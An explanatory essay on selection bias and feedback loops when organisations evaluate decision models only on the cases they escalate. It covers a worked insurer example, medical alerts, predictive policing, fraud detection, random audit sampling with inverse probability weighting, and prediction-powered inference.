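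Researchers often overlooked the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, of which 26% had unrecognised verification bias. Another review found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary disease. Verification bias now affects medical AI too. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a 2026 review of tests for thyroid lumps, found that it was the most frequent bias, because usually only lumps that surgeons removed had a confirmed diagnosis. According to the review, AI systems trained and tested on those lumps will probably do worse on the patients they would be used for.

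### When escalated cases are enough

Reviewing escalated cases is enough for decisions that depend only on precision. To decide how many investigators to hire, or whether investigations pay for themselves, the insurer needs to know that 30% of escalated claims lead to action, but not how much fraud it misses. It can also use the lowest-scoring escalated claims to decide whether to raise the threshold, as the hypothetical hospital could with its alerts.

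Finding specific faults doesn't require representative cases. The angry comments at the Boston hospital group exposed broken alerts even though the clinicians who wrote them weren't representative.

The insurer can even compare the recall of two systems without knowing the recall of either. Suppose it runs its current software and a possible replacement on the same 10,000 claims, and investigators review every claim that either one escalates. The current software catches 300 claims that need action and the replacement catches 360. If *N* is the unknown total that need action, the ratio of their recalls is

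(360/*N*) / (300/*N*) = 1.2

*N* cancels, so the replacement's recall is 20% higher however much fraud both systems miss. If the replacement also raises false alarms from 700 to 740, the insurer knows that switching would catch 60 more frauds and add 40 false alarms, which is probably enough to choose between the systems. But investigators have to review the claims that only the replacement escalates, because the 60 or more extra catches aren't in the current software's queue.

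Sometimes the missing answers become available later. For example, if cardholders report nearly all fraudulent payments within a few months, a bank can wait and then calculate recall from all its payments.

Precision measured on escalated cases applies only to the current escalation rule. Suppose the insurer is pleased with its 30% and lowers the threshold to escalate the next 1,000 claims. Only 180 of the remaining claims need action, so the new batch's precision can't exceed 18% and could be far lower.

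## What happens when the system is updated repeatedly

When the insurer changes its escalation rule based on the log, the new rule determines which claims investigators see next. The insurer then bases its next change on a log that the previous change has already narrowed. Under a fixed rule, the selection bias would stay about the same size, but repeated updates can make it grow.

### A threshold that only rises

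Suppose the insurer's managers want fewer wasted investigations, so they raise the threshold whenever investigators dismiss more than half of the escalated claims. Every round has 10,000 claims, 480 of which need action, and the investigators are still always right.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated claims | 1,000 | 500 | 300 |
| Escalated claims that needed action | 300 | 225 | 165 |
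| Dismissed by investigators | 70% | 55% | 45% |
| Missed claims | 180 | 255 | 315 |
| Recall | 62.5% | 46.9% | 34.4% |

The rule stops there because dismissals have fallen below half. By then the software misses almost two-thirds of the fraud. A dashboard that tracks workload and dismissals would show only improvement. The number of frauds caught also falls, but managers who don't know about the misses could easily conclude that fraud is declining.

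The bias formula also shows the bias growing each round. The share of claims needing action is higher among reviewed claims than among all claims by 25.2 percentage points in round 1, 40.2 in round 2 and 50.2 in round 3.

Each increase also has a worse trade-off than the one before. The first removes 425 false alarms and adds 75 misses, so it is worthwhile only if a missed fraud costs less than about 5.7 wasted investigations. The second removes 140 false alarms and adds 60 misses, so the limit drops to about 2.3. The insurer could have calculated this before each change, because investigators had just reviewed the claims it was about to drop. Afterwards it can't check, because the log would look the same even if fraud among the dropped claims doubled.

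The rule also never lowers the threshold. If fraud halved for a year, dismissals would rise from 45% to about 62%, and the managers would raise the threshold again. When fraud returned to normal, the threshold would stay at the higher level.

Retraining can make this worse. Suppose the insurer retrains its software after each round and labels every unescalated claim as honest. The number of frauds among the "honest" examples rises from 180 to 255 to 315. The software already gives these frauds low scores, and training on the wrong labels makes it score similar claims even lower.

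### Recommendations that nobody sees any more

Singh and colleagues worried that a system might drop a good recommendation because many clinicians lack the skill to follow it. Dropping a recommendation for any reason leads to what they call the "no-self-correction problem". Clinicians no longer see the recommendation, so they can't override it or prove it right by following it.

Their example is a clinic group that has trained its clinicians to refer few patients to heart specialists. The clinicians override recommendations to refer, so the system makes fewer. Some patients who need a specialist then get worse, but the records show only that their heart failure worsened, not that a referral might have helped. Meanwhile, three measures suggest success: the override rate is low, the system predicts clinicians' choices well, and its estimates of their capability have settled.

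Giving more weight to capable clinicians wouldn't help, because they have learned the same habit. Singh and colleagues suggest checking the system against clinical guidelines, using held-out cases to test recommendations it now considers poor, and monitoring what it has stopped recommending. They acknowledge that the problem is hard to detect from inside the system, and they give no data on how often it happens.

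A single update can leave a model rarely flagging a whole group of patients. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) compared two ways of adding laboratory results to a clinical model: updating the existing model and retraining it fully. Each test set had about 889 visits by patients who had no laboratory results and were later admitted to hospital. With an alert list of fixed length, the retrained model flagged about 167 of these visits and the updated model about 38. At a fixed risk cut-off, the updated model flagged more visits overall (23.2% against 20.0%) but caught only 5.8% of the admitted patients without results. A hospital that looked only at responses to alerts would not detect this loss, which the researchers could see because they knew who had been admitted, flagged or not.

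### One-sided feedback

Learning theorists call this kind of problem "apple tasting". Someone sorting apples can find out whether one is bad only by tasting it, and then can't sell it. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long first presented work on the problem in 1992. For the insurer, escalating a claim is like tasting an apple, and it learns nothing about the claims it pays without escalating them.

One-sided feedback corrects only some mistakes. Suppose the insurer keeps escalating a type of claim only while at least 30% of the reviewed ones turn out to be fraudulent. If the true share for a new type is 40%, there is about a 17% chance that the first ten reviewed will include two frauds or fewer. The insurer would then stop escalating the type, and its estimate would stay at 20% or below indefinitely. If the true share were 20% and the first ten happened to include five frauds, the insurer would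 keep reviewing such claims and soon discover that it had overestimated. Because estimates low enough to stop escalation are never corrected, the insurer ends up underestimating fraud over many types of claim.

In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) worked out how one-sided feedback affects the number of mistakes the best possible learner makes. They assumed that the learner has a set of candidate rules, one of which is always right. If the learner sees the answer to every case, the expected number of mistakes over *T* cases either stays below some constant or grows in proportion to *T*, depending on the set of rules. With one-sided feedback, it can also grow in proportion to √*T*. Ignoring constants, this means 100 mistakes in 10,000 cases and 1,000 in a million, so the share of mistakes falls from 1% to 0.1%.

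For such problems, one-sided feedback slows learning but doesn't prevent it. However, this result applies to a learner that escalates some cases mainly to find out the answer, which the insurer's threshold rule never does. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a version in which the learner also chooses which case to decide next, as an organisation with a backlog can, but still gets no feedback on the cases it passes.

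### Fraud alerts and late answers

In card fraud detection, the problem is partly reduced because cardholders eventually report some of the fraud the software missed. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues studied more than 75 million online transactions by European cardholders, about 0.2% of which were fraudulent. In their set-up, a model ranks each day's transactions by risk, and investigators check up to 100 cards and phone the owners. The results of these checks are the only labels available straight away. Other labels come later, when a cardholder disputes a payment or enough time has passed for the bank to presume it genuine. The main experiments assumed that these later labels took a week to arrive.

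The researchers compared a model trained only on investigators' answers with an idealised one trained on immediate, correct labels for every recent transaction. On the larger dataset, the first had an AUC of 0.87 and the second 0.96, so selection made the model clearly worse at ranking transactions in general. But it was better at choosing which transactions to investigate, which was what the bank needed. About 73% of its alerts were fraudulent, compared with 63% for the idealised model, probably because it had trained on the same kind of suspicious transactions it had to choose between.

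Reweighting the investigators' answers to represent all transactions lowered the share of alerts that were fraudulent from 73% to 68%. The best method trained one model on investigators' answers and another on the delayed labels, then averaged their scores, and 77% of its alerts were fraudulent. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues say the delayed labels avoid the selection bias but may be out of date because fraudsters change their methods. When the researchers joined transactions from different months to create a sudden change, the share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 12.5% for the model trained only on delayed labels and by 7.7% for the combined one.

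These results suggest that a bank should keep both sources of labels. They are weaker evidence on whether the bias grows over time, because the researchers mostly reported averages over the whole period. Their measures also count a fraud as a genuine payment if neither the investigators nor the cardholder noticed it.

### Patrols that follow their own records

A loop with no outside information can run away completely. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed software that uses crime records to decide where to send police. Their simplest version has one officer and two areas:

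1. Each day, the chance of sending the officer to an area equals that area's share of all recorded crime.
2. If the officer finds a crime there, it goes into the records.
3. The software uses the new totals to choose the next day's area.

Suppose patrols find crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to another. The researchers proved that the share of patrols sent to the second area eventually approaches 100%, because more patrols there produce more records, which lead to more patrols. If the two rates are equal, the share settles at a random value that depends on the starting records, instead of at an even split.

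They also simulated the process for the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug incidents. Based on estimated drug use, one area should have had 56.7% of the patrols. Across 1,000 runs, the model converged on sending every patrol to that area.

Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols should be proportional to crime. That goal is debatable, because an officer who always visits the 11% area finds the most crime. But the records are misleading whatever the goal, because they suggest that nearly all crime happens in one area. If crime later moved to the other area, no officer would be there to record it.

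Their remedy is to discard more records from the places police visit more. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the software ignores 90% of the incidents that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. This cancels the effect of the unequal patrols, and in the simulations the model learned the correct shares. The researchers applied the same filter to the inputs of PredPol, a commercial policing product. In 300 simulated years, its unfiltered predictions fluctuated wildly and did not settle at the correct share, while the filtered ones stayed around it. The simulations assumed that officers on patrol find crime at its true rate, and the researchers warn that the filter might fail if that assumption is wrong.

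### When the system's advice changes the outcome

The insurer could still fix its records by investigating paid claims, but in a hospital, acting on a prediction can change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes loops where earlier predictions affect which data a model gets from loops where decisions affect the outcomes it learns from. In the second kind of loop, even a complete record of every patient would be misleading.

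Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would die without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and save 20 of the 40. The hospital retrains the model on these records, and it predicts a 20% risk of death for similar patients. If the alert threshold is 30%, the new version doesn't flag them. If doctors then stop giving the extra treatment, 40 of the next 100 die, and a version retrained on those records flags such patients again.

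Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, simulated this with records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors followed a model's advice and how well the treatment worked, and compared models at thresholds that gave 90% sensitivity.

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
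| Retrain a model that predicts death, after doctors have used it | It lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining |
| Build a new model that predicts death, after doctors have used one for kidney injury | It lost 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Use both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The second result means a hospital can't avoid the problem by leaving its models unchanged, because one model's success changes the data another receives. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every situation. The ranges are wide because they depend on how often doctors follow the model and how well the treatment works, which hospitals rarely know in advance.

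A feedback loop can also make a harmful model look accurate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. After retraining, the model predicts 0%. Even if ECMO improves enough to save some of these patients, the hospital will have no record of the benefit because none of them receive it.

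*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* makes the same point about tests that use brain recordings to predict recovery. If a wrong prediction of a poor outcome leads to that outcome, the prediction goes into the data as correct, and a model trained on that data learns to repeat the mistake.

### Monitoring a model that works

Preventing a predicted outcome makes the prediction look wrong, so a hospital could abandon a model because it was succeeding. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a model whose true accuracy never changed. When its alerts raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, its sensitivity appeared about 40% lower than it really was, and its precision about 65% lower.

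Their correction estimates how many bad outcomes the model prevented and adds them back. Let *A* mean that a patient had an alert and *D* that the bad outcome occurred, and let CE be the change in the overall rate of bad outcomes caused by using the model. CE is negative if the model helps. The corrected precision is

P(*D* | *A*) − CE / P(*A*)

For example, suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients have alerts, and bad outcomes occur in 200 of those and in 100 of the others. The observed precision is 20% and sensitivity is 67% (200 of 300). Suppose also that the treatment lowers risk by 20 percentage points in those who get it, and that the model has increased the share of patients treated from 10% to 15%. CE is −0.2 × 0.05, or −0.01, which means that 100 bad outcomes were prevented among the 10,000 patients. The corrected precision is 30% and sensitivity is 75% (300 of 400).

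In the simulations, the method closely recovered the true figures. In practice, the hospital needs a good estimate of the treatment's effect, and Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether the estimate accounts for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients. They also assume that the model influences doctors only through alerts, so the outcomes of patients without alerts need no correction. The hospital still has to know those outcomes, so the method can't help an insurer that never investigates the claims it doesn't escalate.

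Any such correction also depends on knowing when the model affected care. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that Vaid and colleagues recommended tracking how and when predictions influence decisions, because most proposed remedies rely on that information. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) notes that records still may not show whether anyone used a model for a particular patient, and that recorded use doesn't show how the clinician responded. A detailed override log would provide some of this missing information.

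### When loops fade

Independent information can stop a loop from running away. In the Oakland example, residents also report crimes, and their reports don't depend on where police patrol. The formula that Ensign and colleagues derived gives the long-run share of patrols for any mix of residents' reports and crimes that officers discover. For the area that should have 56.7% of the patrols, it works out as follows:

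| Weight on residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 25% | 66% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 56.7% |

Even a modest weight on reports removes much of the error. This assumes that people in both areas report crime at its true rate, which is unlikely. PredPol also did worse than the formula suggests, and still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports.

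The error in a feedback loop can also level off because each decision has only a limited effect. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated a recommendation system whose decisions raised or lowered the probability of a positive outcome by 20%. The model started without bias, and its error grew as it retrained on the outcomes it had influenced. After about 10,000 steps, its predictions settled at roughly 0.2 above the true value for one group and 0.2 below it for the other, and further retraining did not correct them.

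Some feedback loops reverse direction. In the example of the 100 flagged patients, the model's success lowers its risk estimates, and the deaths that follow raise them again. The estimates swing back and forth instead of drifting in one direction, but patients die when the estimates fall too low. The estimates recover only because the hospital records deaths among patients the model didn't flag. The insurer has no equivalent record, so its loop stops only when dismissals reach the managers' target, at which point recall is 34.4%.

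### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations, or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any such loops with appropriate measures. The article doesn't specify a method or a limit on the bias.

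The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

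The phrase "continue to learn" clearly covers a high-risk model that retrains itself on its own results. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a fixed model whose threshold managers raise by hand every few months, although raising the threshold this way can produce the same spiral.

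## Correcting the bias by sampling cases for review

As the insurer kept raising its threshold, recall fell to 34.4%, but the log didn't show the drop. The remedy is to have investigators review a random selection of the claims the software paid. An audit sample is a set of cases, including unescalated ones, drawn at random with known probabilities. Utah's plan to check 5–10% of Doctronic's renewals would produce an audit sample if the cases for physicians to review were chosen at random.

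### Drawing and weighting the sample

Go back to the insurer's original threshold, with 1,000 escalated claims and 9,000 unescalated ones. The procedure has five steps:

1. Give every claim some chance of review. Investigators still review all the escalated claims, and each unescalated claim gets a 5% chance.
2. Let a random number generator pick the claims. If investigators can swap out a claim because the file is long, nobody knows its real chance of review.
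3. Store the probability with the claim, because the insurer may change its threshold or sampling rate later.
4. Review the sampled claims as carefully as the escalated ones, preferably without telling investigators which are which.
5. Count each reviewed claim as one divided by its probability of review.

The last step is inverse probability weighting. A 5% sample of 9,000 claims is 450, and about nine will be fraudulent. Each of the nine counts as 1/0.05, or 20 claims, so the insurer estimates that it missed 180 frauds. The 300 frauds among the escalated claims count once each. Estimated recall is therefore 300/480, or 62.5%, which is the true figure.

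As in the bias formula, *Y* is 1 for claims that need action and *R* is 1 for reviewed ones. If π is a claim's probability of review, the estimated number of claims needing action is

Σ *R*·*Y* / π

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, named after a 1952 paper, weights each reviewed claim by 1/π, where π is the claim's probability of being selected for review. Each claim therefore counts on average as π × 1/π, or exactly one, however different the reviewed claims are from the rest. Random selection also guarantees the missing-at-random and overlap conditions.

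### How many reviews it takes

Nine is only the average, and a particular sample could easily contain five frauds or fourteen. The variance of the estimate is roughly the number of missed claims times (1/π − 1). Here that is 180 × 19, or 3,420, so the standard error is the square root of 3,420, or about 58. The 95% range is about two standard errors either way, or roughly 65 to 295 missed claims, which puts the insurer's recall between about 50% and 82%.

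That is enough to reject the 100% recall in the log, but not to tell whether the software misses a fifth of the fraud or half of it. More reviews narrow the range:

| Unescalated claims reviewed | Expected frauds found | Each counts as | 95% range for missed claims | 95% range for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 (5%) | 9 | 20 | 65–295 | 50%–82% |
| 900 (10%) | 18 | 10 | 101–259 | 54%–75% |
| 1,800 (20%) | 36 | 5 | 127–233 | 56%–70% |
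| 4,500 (50%) | 90 | 2 | 154–206 | 59%–66% |

Halving the range takes about four times as many reviews. The width of the range depends mostly on how many frauds the sample contains, not on the percentage sampled. An insurer ten times the size would find about 90 frauds with a 5% sample and could estimate recall at between 58% and 68%. The smaller insurer could get an equally narrow range by pooling ten rounds of sampling, provided that its threshold and fraud rate stayed about the same.

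These ranges are approximate. With only nine fraudulent claims found, a method designed for small counts gives a range of about 80 to 340 missed claims. The ranges also assume that investigators judge correctly. If they wrongly called 1% of the honest claims fraudulent, the estimate would rise from 180 to nearly 270.

### Putting the reviews where they tell you most

The insurer knows each claim's score, so it can divide the 9,000 claims into score bands, called strata, and sample each at its own rate. Neyman allocation makes the number of reviews in each band proportional to the band's size times the spread of the answers within it. For a yes-or-no question where yes is rare, the spread is roughly the square root of the share of yes answers.

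Suppose the 180 missed frauds are distributed like this:

| Score band | Claims | Frauds | Size × √rate | Reviews | Each counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 316 | 135 | 7.4 |
| Middle | 3,000 | 60 (2%) | 424 | 180 | 16.7 |
| Lowest | 5,000 | 20 (0.4%) | 316 | 135 | 37 |

The total is still 450 reviews, but the margin of error on the number of missed claims shrinks from ±115 to ±94. An even sample would need about 650 reviews to match that margin. The uneven sample should also yield about 18 frauds instead of nine.

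The insurer doesn't know the fraud rates in advance, so it must start with a small pilot sample. The pilot may well find no fraud in the lowest band, and if the insurer put a rate of zero into the formula, that band would get no more reviews. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, avoids this by assuming an error rate of 3/*n* in any group where a pilot of *n* cases found no errors. If a claim had a 5% chance of entering through one sample and a 20% chance through another, its overall probability of selection is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80, or 24%.

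Some errors also cost more than others. If a $200,000 claim enters through a 5% sample and proves fraudulent, it adds $4 million to the estimated losses, so the insurer should probably review all of its largest claims. If one group's claims take four times as long to check as another's, that group should get half as many reviews, other things being equal. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library, GLIDE, that does Neyman allocation and can also set sampling probabilities based on the cost of a model's answer and of an expert's.

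### Using a model's predictions without trusting them

Suppose the insurer has a language model read the full file of every unescalated claim. The model flags 225 claims, of which 135 are frauds, and misses another 45 frauds. If the insurer counted every flagged claim as a fraud, it would estimate 225 frauds among the unescalated claims when there are 180, and it would not know how large the error was.

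Prediction-powered inference combines predictions for every case with expert answers for a sample. The name dates from 2023, but *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) traces the method to older work on missing data and survey sampling. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give a version that allows unequal sampling probabilities. If *m* is the model's prediction for a claim, the estimated total is

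Σ [ *m* + (*R*/π)·(*Y* − *m*) ]

The first part adds up the predictions for all the claims. The second subtracts each reviewed claim's prediction from the investigator's answer and scales up the differences to represent all the claims. For the insurer, the predictions add up to 225. On average, a 5% sample contains 11.25 flagged claims and 9 frauds, a difference of −2.25. Multiplying this by 20 gives −45, and adding that to 225 gives the correct total of 180.

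The correction also works with a terrible model. If the model flagged 2,000 claims at random, the average sample would contain 100 flagged claims and 9 frauds. The correction would be −91 × 20, or −1,820, and the estimate would again be 180. This works because *R*/π averages one, so each claim contributes *m* + (*Y* − *m*) on average, and *m* cancels. The predictions must not depend on which claims the sample includes, so the insurer should finalize them before drawing it.

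A bad model does hurt precision, though. The variance from sampling is the sum, over all claims, of

(1/π − 1)·(*Y* − *m*)²

which grows as the predictions get worse. The model that flagged at random would widen the margin from ±115 to about ±390. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the usual safeguard, which is to multiply every prediction by a number λ. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and setting λ to zero ignores the model. A well-chosen λ makes the estimate at least as precise as one from the expert answers alone. The method can't create information that the model doesn't have, however. The sample-size formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reduce to the ordinary ones when the predictions are uninformative.

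Predictions work better as probabilities than as yes-or-no flags. If the insurer knows from past audits that about 60% of flagged claims and 0.5% of the others need action, it can use those figures as *m*. With a uniform 5% sample, the margin falls to ±85.

The insurer can narrow the margin further by reviewing more of the claims where the model is least certain, which Zrnic and Candès call active statistical inference. The model is quite uncertain about a flagged claim with a 60% chance of fraud, so the insurer might review 67 of the 225 flagged claims and 383 of the other 8,775. The margin then falls to about ±65. An even sample without the model would need about 1,260 reviews to match that. (This is rough, because the 383 would contain only about two frauds.) In some experiments on opinion surveys, census records and protein data, their method needed over 80% fewer labels than classical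 methods.

### What goes wrong with tiny probabilities

An insurer that trusted its low scores might give the 5,000 lowest-scoring claims only a 0.1% chance of review. It would then review about five of them, and each fraud it found would count as 1,000. These claims contain 20 frauds, so the sample has about a 2% chance of including one.

So about 98% of the time, the insurer would find no fraud in the lowest band and estimate that it contains none. The other 2% of the time, it would usually estimate 1,000. The average is the correct 20, so the method is still unbiased, but no single audit would produce an estimate close to 20. This spread is reflected in the variance formula, where 1/π − 1 is 19 at a 5% probability and 999 at 0.1%.

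Active sampling is prone to this problem because it gives the smallest probabilities to the cases where the model seems most certain. If the model is confidently wrong about a few of them, any that are sampled get very large weights. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports that poor uncertainty scores can make the estimates very noisy. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, also call the approach brittle and propose learning the sampling rule from data, within a family of smooth rules. Wu (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, updated both the predictions and the choice of cases as labels arrived, and found that this extra adaptivity sometimes helped and sometimes hurt compared with simpler methods, including uniform sampling.

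A simple protection is to choose half the reviews at random, with equal chances for every claim, and use the model to choose the rest. With 450 reviews, every claim then has at least a 2.5% chance of being reviewed, and no reviewed claim counts as more than 40 claims. This gives up some of the possible saving, but the insurer no longer depends on how well the model predicts its own errors.

### Reading the records a model didn't flag

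People who check a model's labels often read only the cases it flagged. Farahat shows that this can mislead, using 35,618 LinkedIn job postings that a small language model had sorted into remote and non-remote. About 95% of the postings the model flagged were remote according to their text, but it missed 55% of the postings that employers had marked as remote.

The model tended to miss long postings that mentioned remote work only once. These postings paid about 8% more than similar remote postings that the model caught, so the labels made the pay gap between remote and other jobs look nearly 40% smaller than it was. Removing the misses from the labels fixed this, but removing the false alarms did not.

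Farahat's audit covered 650 postings, drawn from both flagged and unflagged postings in each of ten groups. A language model and a person read them without seeing the salary or the original label. Hiding the salary may have mattered, because when the person had read some of the postings with the salary visible, the relationship between pay and being labeled remote was about three times as steep, although the sample was too small to be sure.

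The largest group contained about 28,500 unflagged postings with no keyword suggesting remote work. Early on, each posting read in that group represented about 300 others. None of those read were remote, but up to 3.3% of the group, or about 940 postings, could still have been. After 336 readings with none remote, the upper bound fell below 0.9%, or about 255 postings. Although these readings found no remote jobs, they ruled out a large number of missed ones.

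Farahat could do all this by reading because the posting usually reveals whether the job is remote. But a fraudulent insurance claim may look normal on paper, so investigators doing an audit may have to phone claimants or inspect the damage, which burdens those who have done nothing wrong.

### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long accepted the burden of reviewing randomly sampled cases. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) describe its two kinds of audit in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. Targeted audits select returns that look likely to understate tax. Research audits examine about 15,000 returns a year, drawn at random within strata, and check each one almost line by line.

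The IRS uses the research audits, not the targeted ones, to estimate the total tax that people fail to report and to train the model that scores returns to choose which to audit. US law also requires many federal agencies to estimate their improper payments. Government guidance from 2018 specified "statistically valid" estimates with a margin of error of 3 percentage points or less, but later guidance gave agencies more discretion.

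Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could both find underpaid tax and estimate the average underpayment across all returns. They treated the research audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population of returns and used several methods to choose 600 returns a year. A greedy method always picked the returns with the highest predicted underpayment. A second method chose a tenth of its audits at random and the rest greedily. Both used a model to estimate the average. Their own method, adaptive bin sampling, grouped returns by predicted underpayment and sampled more from the higher groups, using known selection probabilities. It then estimated the average with inverse probability weighting.

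| Method | Tax found over nine years | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Greedy, with a tenth random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Bias here is how far the estimates were from the truth on average, spread is their standard deviation, and the typical error of a single estimate combines the two. Adaptive bin sampling found nearly as much tax as the greedy method and had almost no bias, but its typical error was about 31%, compared with about 19% for the greedy method. The greedy method with a tenth of its audits chosen at random had a typical error of about 10%, the lowest of the four methods.

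An agency that needed one good estimate from 600 audits might therefore reasonably choose the method that ranked third on bias. But Henderson and colleagues argue that public agencies need a guarantee against bias. One practical reason to agree is that spread shrinks with more audits and averages out over the years, whereas bias can persist indefinitely. Measuring the bias also requires random audits. The researchers knew the greedy method was off by 16.4% only because they had a random sample to compare it with.

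They also note that research audits may miss well-hidden income among the rich. Random selection makes the audited returns representative, but it doesn't help auditors find income hidden in offshore accounts.

### Control groups in benefit checks

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses a random control group to check a fraud model. People who apply for Universal Credit, a benefit for those on a low income or out of work, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The model scores each request, and staff decide whether to pay the ones it rates high-risk.

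DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, explains that staff also get a random sample of low-risk requests, partly to find fraud that the model missed. Unlike the reviews in most override logs, these reviews are blind, because staff don't see the risk rating and don't know that the model sent them the case.

DWP combines the low-risk sample with an equal-sized random sample of high-risk requests. It reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as this combined sample. Without weighting, the ratio could not exceed 2, because the combined sample would have at least half the fraud rate of the high-risk group. DWP presumably weights the two halves to represent all requests, though it doesn't explain the calculation.

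If so, the model's recall equals 2.9 times the share of requests it rates high-risk. A model that flagged 5% of requests would catch 14.5% of the fraud, and one that flagged 20% would catch 58%. But DWP withholds the scale of the tool's use from its transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, so outsiders can't calculate the recall.

DWP may not know the total amount of fraud either. Its most senior civil servant wrote in a letter to MPs that it has no "formal random enquiry programme" for advances and so "cannot give precise statistics" (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). DWP infers from wider figures that fraud and error in advances came to between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25. Over three years, the model had directly saved less than £5 million by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. That is under £1.7 million a year, which could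 be most of the fraud or, if the true figure is near £60 million, about 3% of it. With a large enough control group and recorded probabilities, DWP could narrow that range considerably.

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making every decision. Those decisions can show the model's precision, but measuring its recall requires staff to also review claims it didn't select.

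### Reading a record versus changing a decision

Farahat's readers could not affect anyone, because the employers had already written and published the postings. Likewise, when an investigator reads the file of a paid claim, the claimant has already received the same decision as everyone else with that score. The main concerns are privacy and what to do about anything the reviewer finds. A pharmacist who discovers a dangerous prescription during an audit has to tell the doctor, but should record a judgement first so that the warning doesn't alter the data.

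DWP's control group goes further because staff check the requests before payment, so a randomly chosen request can be refused when it would otherwise have been paid. Even an honest claimant may have to wait, and a day's delay matters to someone who needs the money for food. High-risk requests that staff approved took a median of one day longer to pay than requests that no fraud control had referred, which were usually paid the same day. Randomly chosen low-risk requests probably face a similar delay.

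With selective labels, even a careful review can't show what would have happened under a different decision. To find out, someone would have to make that decision for some people and observe the outcomes, which machine learning researchers call exploration.

Exploration can supply the missing outcomes, but it deliberately exposes people to decisions that the organisation thinks are worse. At the hypothetical hospital, 30 of the 500 lowest-scoring alerts warn of real danger. If the hospital hid 50 of the 500 at random to see what doctors would do, about three dangerous orders would go ahead without a warning. A pharmacist could watch those 50 orders and step in, but then the hospital would learn less about the harm.

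The law rules out some experiments. A judge has to base a decision to detain someone on the facts of the case, so a court can't detain people at random to improve its data. A benefits agency has a similar duty to people who qualify for a payment. In medicine, researchers generally randomise treatment only when experts are unsure which option is better, and they need an ethics committee's approval and usually the patient's consent. These duties still apply if an organisation calls the experiment a software test.

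Exploration is easiest to defend when the harm is small and reversible, and when the organisation bears it. An insurer that randomly pays 2% of the small claims it would normally refuse mostly risks its own money. Refusing 2% of the claims it would normally pay would be much harder to justify. Cases near the threshold are also better candidates because the system is least sure about them, but the results then apply only to those cases. For example, a court that released more borderline defendants would not learn how the defendants it considered most dangerous would behave if released.

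Reviewers can often learn the outcome in a safer way. A software company can run a sample of the commands its programmers refused in a disposable copy of the system, where deleting a database does no harm. The copy can't reproduce every effect, such as an email reaching a real customer, but the company can answer many questions without running the command on the real system. Similarly, Henderson and colleagues compared their methods on old audits, so their study didn't cause any extra audits.

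### Does random review waste expert time?

In the insurer's even sample, 441 of the 450 reviews would find nothing wrong. The full sample would require skilled work equal to 45% of what investigators already do on escalated claims. If they had no spare time, the insurer would have to take them off other work to do these reviews.

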